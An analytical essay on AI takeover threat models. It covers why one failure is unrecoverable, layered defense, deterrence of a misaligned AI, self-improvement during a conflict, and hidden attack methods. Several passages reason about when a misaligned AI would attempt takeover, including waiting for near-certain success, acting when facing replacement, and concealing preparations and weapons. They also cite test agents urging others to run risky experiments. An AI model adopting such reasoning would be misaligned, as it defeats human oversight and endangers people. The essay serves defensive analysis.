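
### Failure with no second chance

Banks can tolerate fraud because no single theft destroys them, and each one helps them detect the next. A successful AI takeover would leave nobody to learn from it. Even defenders with a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, an excellent record for a card issuer, would have only a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of stopping 100 independent attempts.

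The usual answer is to build several layers of defense. If an AI had to get past five independent layers and each stopped it half the time, it would succeed in only about 3 percent of attempts. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out the weakness in this plan. If winning in one field is enough for a takeover, strong defenses in the other fields don't help. The post calls this the single domain theorem. A sufficiently deadly virus might be enough on its own, and the post tentatively rates biology as strongly favoring attack today.

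Nuclear war is the nearest precedent for a loss that no country can absorb. States have no effective missile defense, and have avoided nuclear war for 80 years by making sure that nobody wanted to attack. The colonial wars also include final defeats, such as the fall of the Aztec capital a year after its people had driven Cortés out.

A failed attempt would also be bad for the AI, because it would reveal the AI's aims, and people could then shut down every copy and search for similar AIs. An AI that understood this might wait until it was nearly certain to win, so there would be few attempts but each would be very dangerous. A less patient AI might try early and fail, which would give people a warning, but defenders cannot count on this happening.

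### Deterring an AI

Nuclear deterrence worked on governments that had cities and citizens to lose. It is less clear what a misaligned AI would fear. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence in which states would expect rivals to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominating them. This would restrain governments and companies rather than the AI itself.

Threatening a misaligned AI with shutdown, the obvious deterrent, may fail because the AI expects to be shut down anyway. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it expects developers to replace it within months even if it behaves well, and it values that future at 0, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. If it values that future at 5, it should try only when its chance of success is above 5 percent. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord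 making a similar point, that a model facing replacement may have to act as soon as it has any chance. An AI could also attack because it overestimated its chances or because it wanted something much smaller than control of the world.

Agents behaved a little like this in July. Some believed they had already spoiled their scores, and other agents persuaded them to run experiments that would probably end their work, since they had nothing left to lose. The stakes were only test results, so the resemblance may be limited.

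Developers might also change this calculation by giving the AI a reason to expect a better outcome from cooperating. For example, they could promise to preserve old models or grant some of their harmless requests. Such a promise would help only if the AI believed it and wanted something that people could safely give. Defenders can also discourage an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, which doesn't require knowing what the AI fears. Chip cards worked this way, stopping most counterfeiting by thieves the police never caught.

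### Improvement during the contest

Attackers have always improved their weapons, but people had to design and build each new version. Some computer viruses changed their own code, though only by rules their programmers had written. An AI that could do research might make itself more capable during the conflict.

The effect on strategy stealing could be large, because the symmetry argument assumes that all parties gain influence equally well. Suppose people start with 99 times as much as the AI and double their resources every two months, while the AI doubles its own every month. The AI catches up in about 13 months, whereas it would never catch up if both doubled at the same rate.

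*The polarity problem* models a contest between an AI attacker and an AI defender based on how long the attacker needs to develop an attack, how long the defender needs to develop a defense, and how far the defender lags behind. In the simplest case, the attacker wins if its attack is ready before the defense. Suppose the attack takes five months, the defense takes four, and the defender starts three months late. The defense is ready after seven months, two months too late. If better AI halves both development times but the lag stays at three months, the attack is ready after two and a half months and the defense after five. The gap grows from two months to two and a half even though both sides improved equally, so a late start becomes more dangerous as research speeds up.

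Defenders can hope that two obstacles would slow a misaligned AI's efforts to build a better model. First, training one takes a great deal of computing power, which is hard to hide and which people mostly control. A stolen copy running on hacked machines would improve slowly, if at all, though an AI working unnoticed in its developer's own data center would not face this limit. Second, a more capable successor might not share the AI's aims, so the AI might hesitate to build one until it had solved the alignment problem that its developers had failed to solve.

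### Methods that stay hidden until used

A defender can copy only what it can see. For months, British bombers dropped radar-jamming strips of the wrong length because nobody in Britain knew about Germany's new night-fighter radar, and German naval officers never learned how the Bombe worked. A misaligned AI could develop a weapon or a way to manipulate people and show no sign of it until it acted. This problem is harder to address than Wei Dai's worry about strategies too subtle to understand, because people would have nothing to examine.

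Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to test a new method, and untested methods often disappoint. The Germans at Ypres had so little confidence in chlorine that they kept no reserves ready to exploit any success. An AI could run simulations, but a plan that depended on how millions of people would react might be hard to test without revealing it. The AI would also have to hide its preparations from defenders using their own AI to look for them.

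Defenders can try to discover attack methods before attackers do. Project Glasswing did this for software flaws, and a developer can ask a trusted model how it would attack if it were misaligned. This works best when the trusted model is at least as capable as the misaligned one. If the trusted model is secretly misaligned too, it could leave out the most dangerous ideas.

Some defenses work without anyone predicting the attack. Filtered air would protect people from many airborne diseases that nobody has identified, as Harrison's respirator protected soldiers from several gases. But the filters would need to be in place before anyone knew of a threat, because people facing a hidden biological weapon might not survive a wait as long as the one the British army endured for the respirator.
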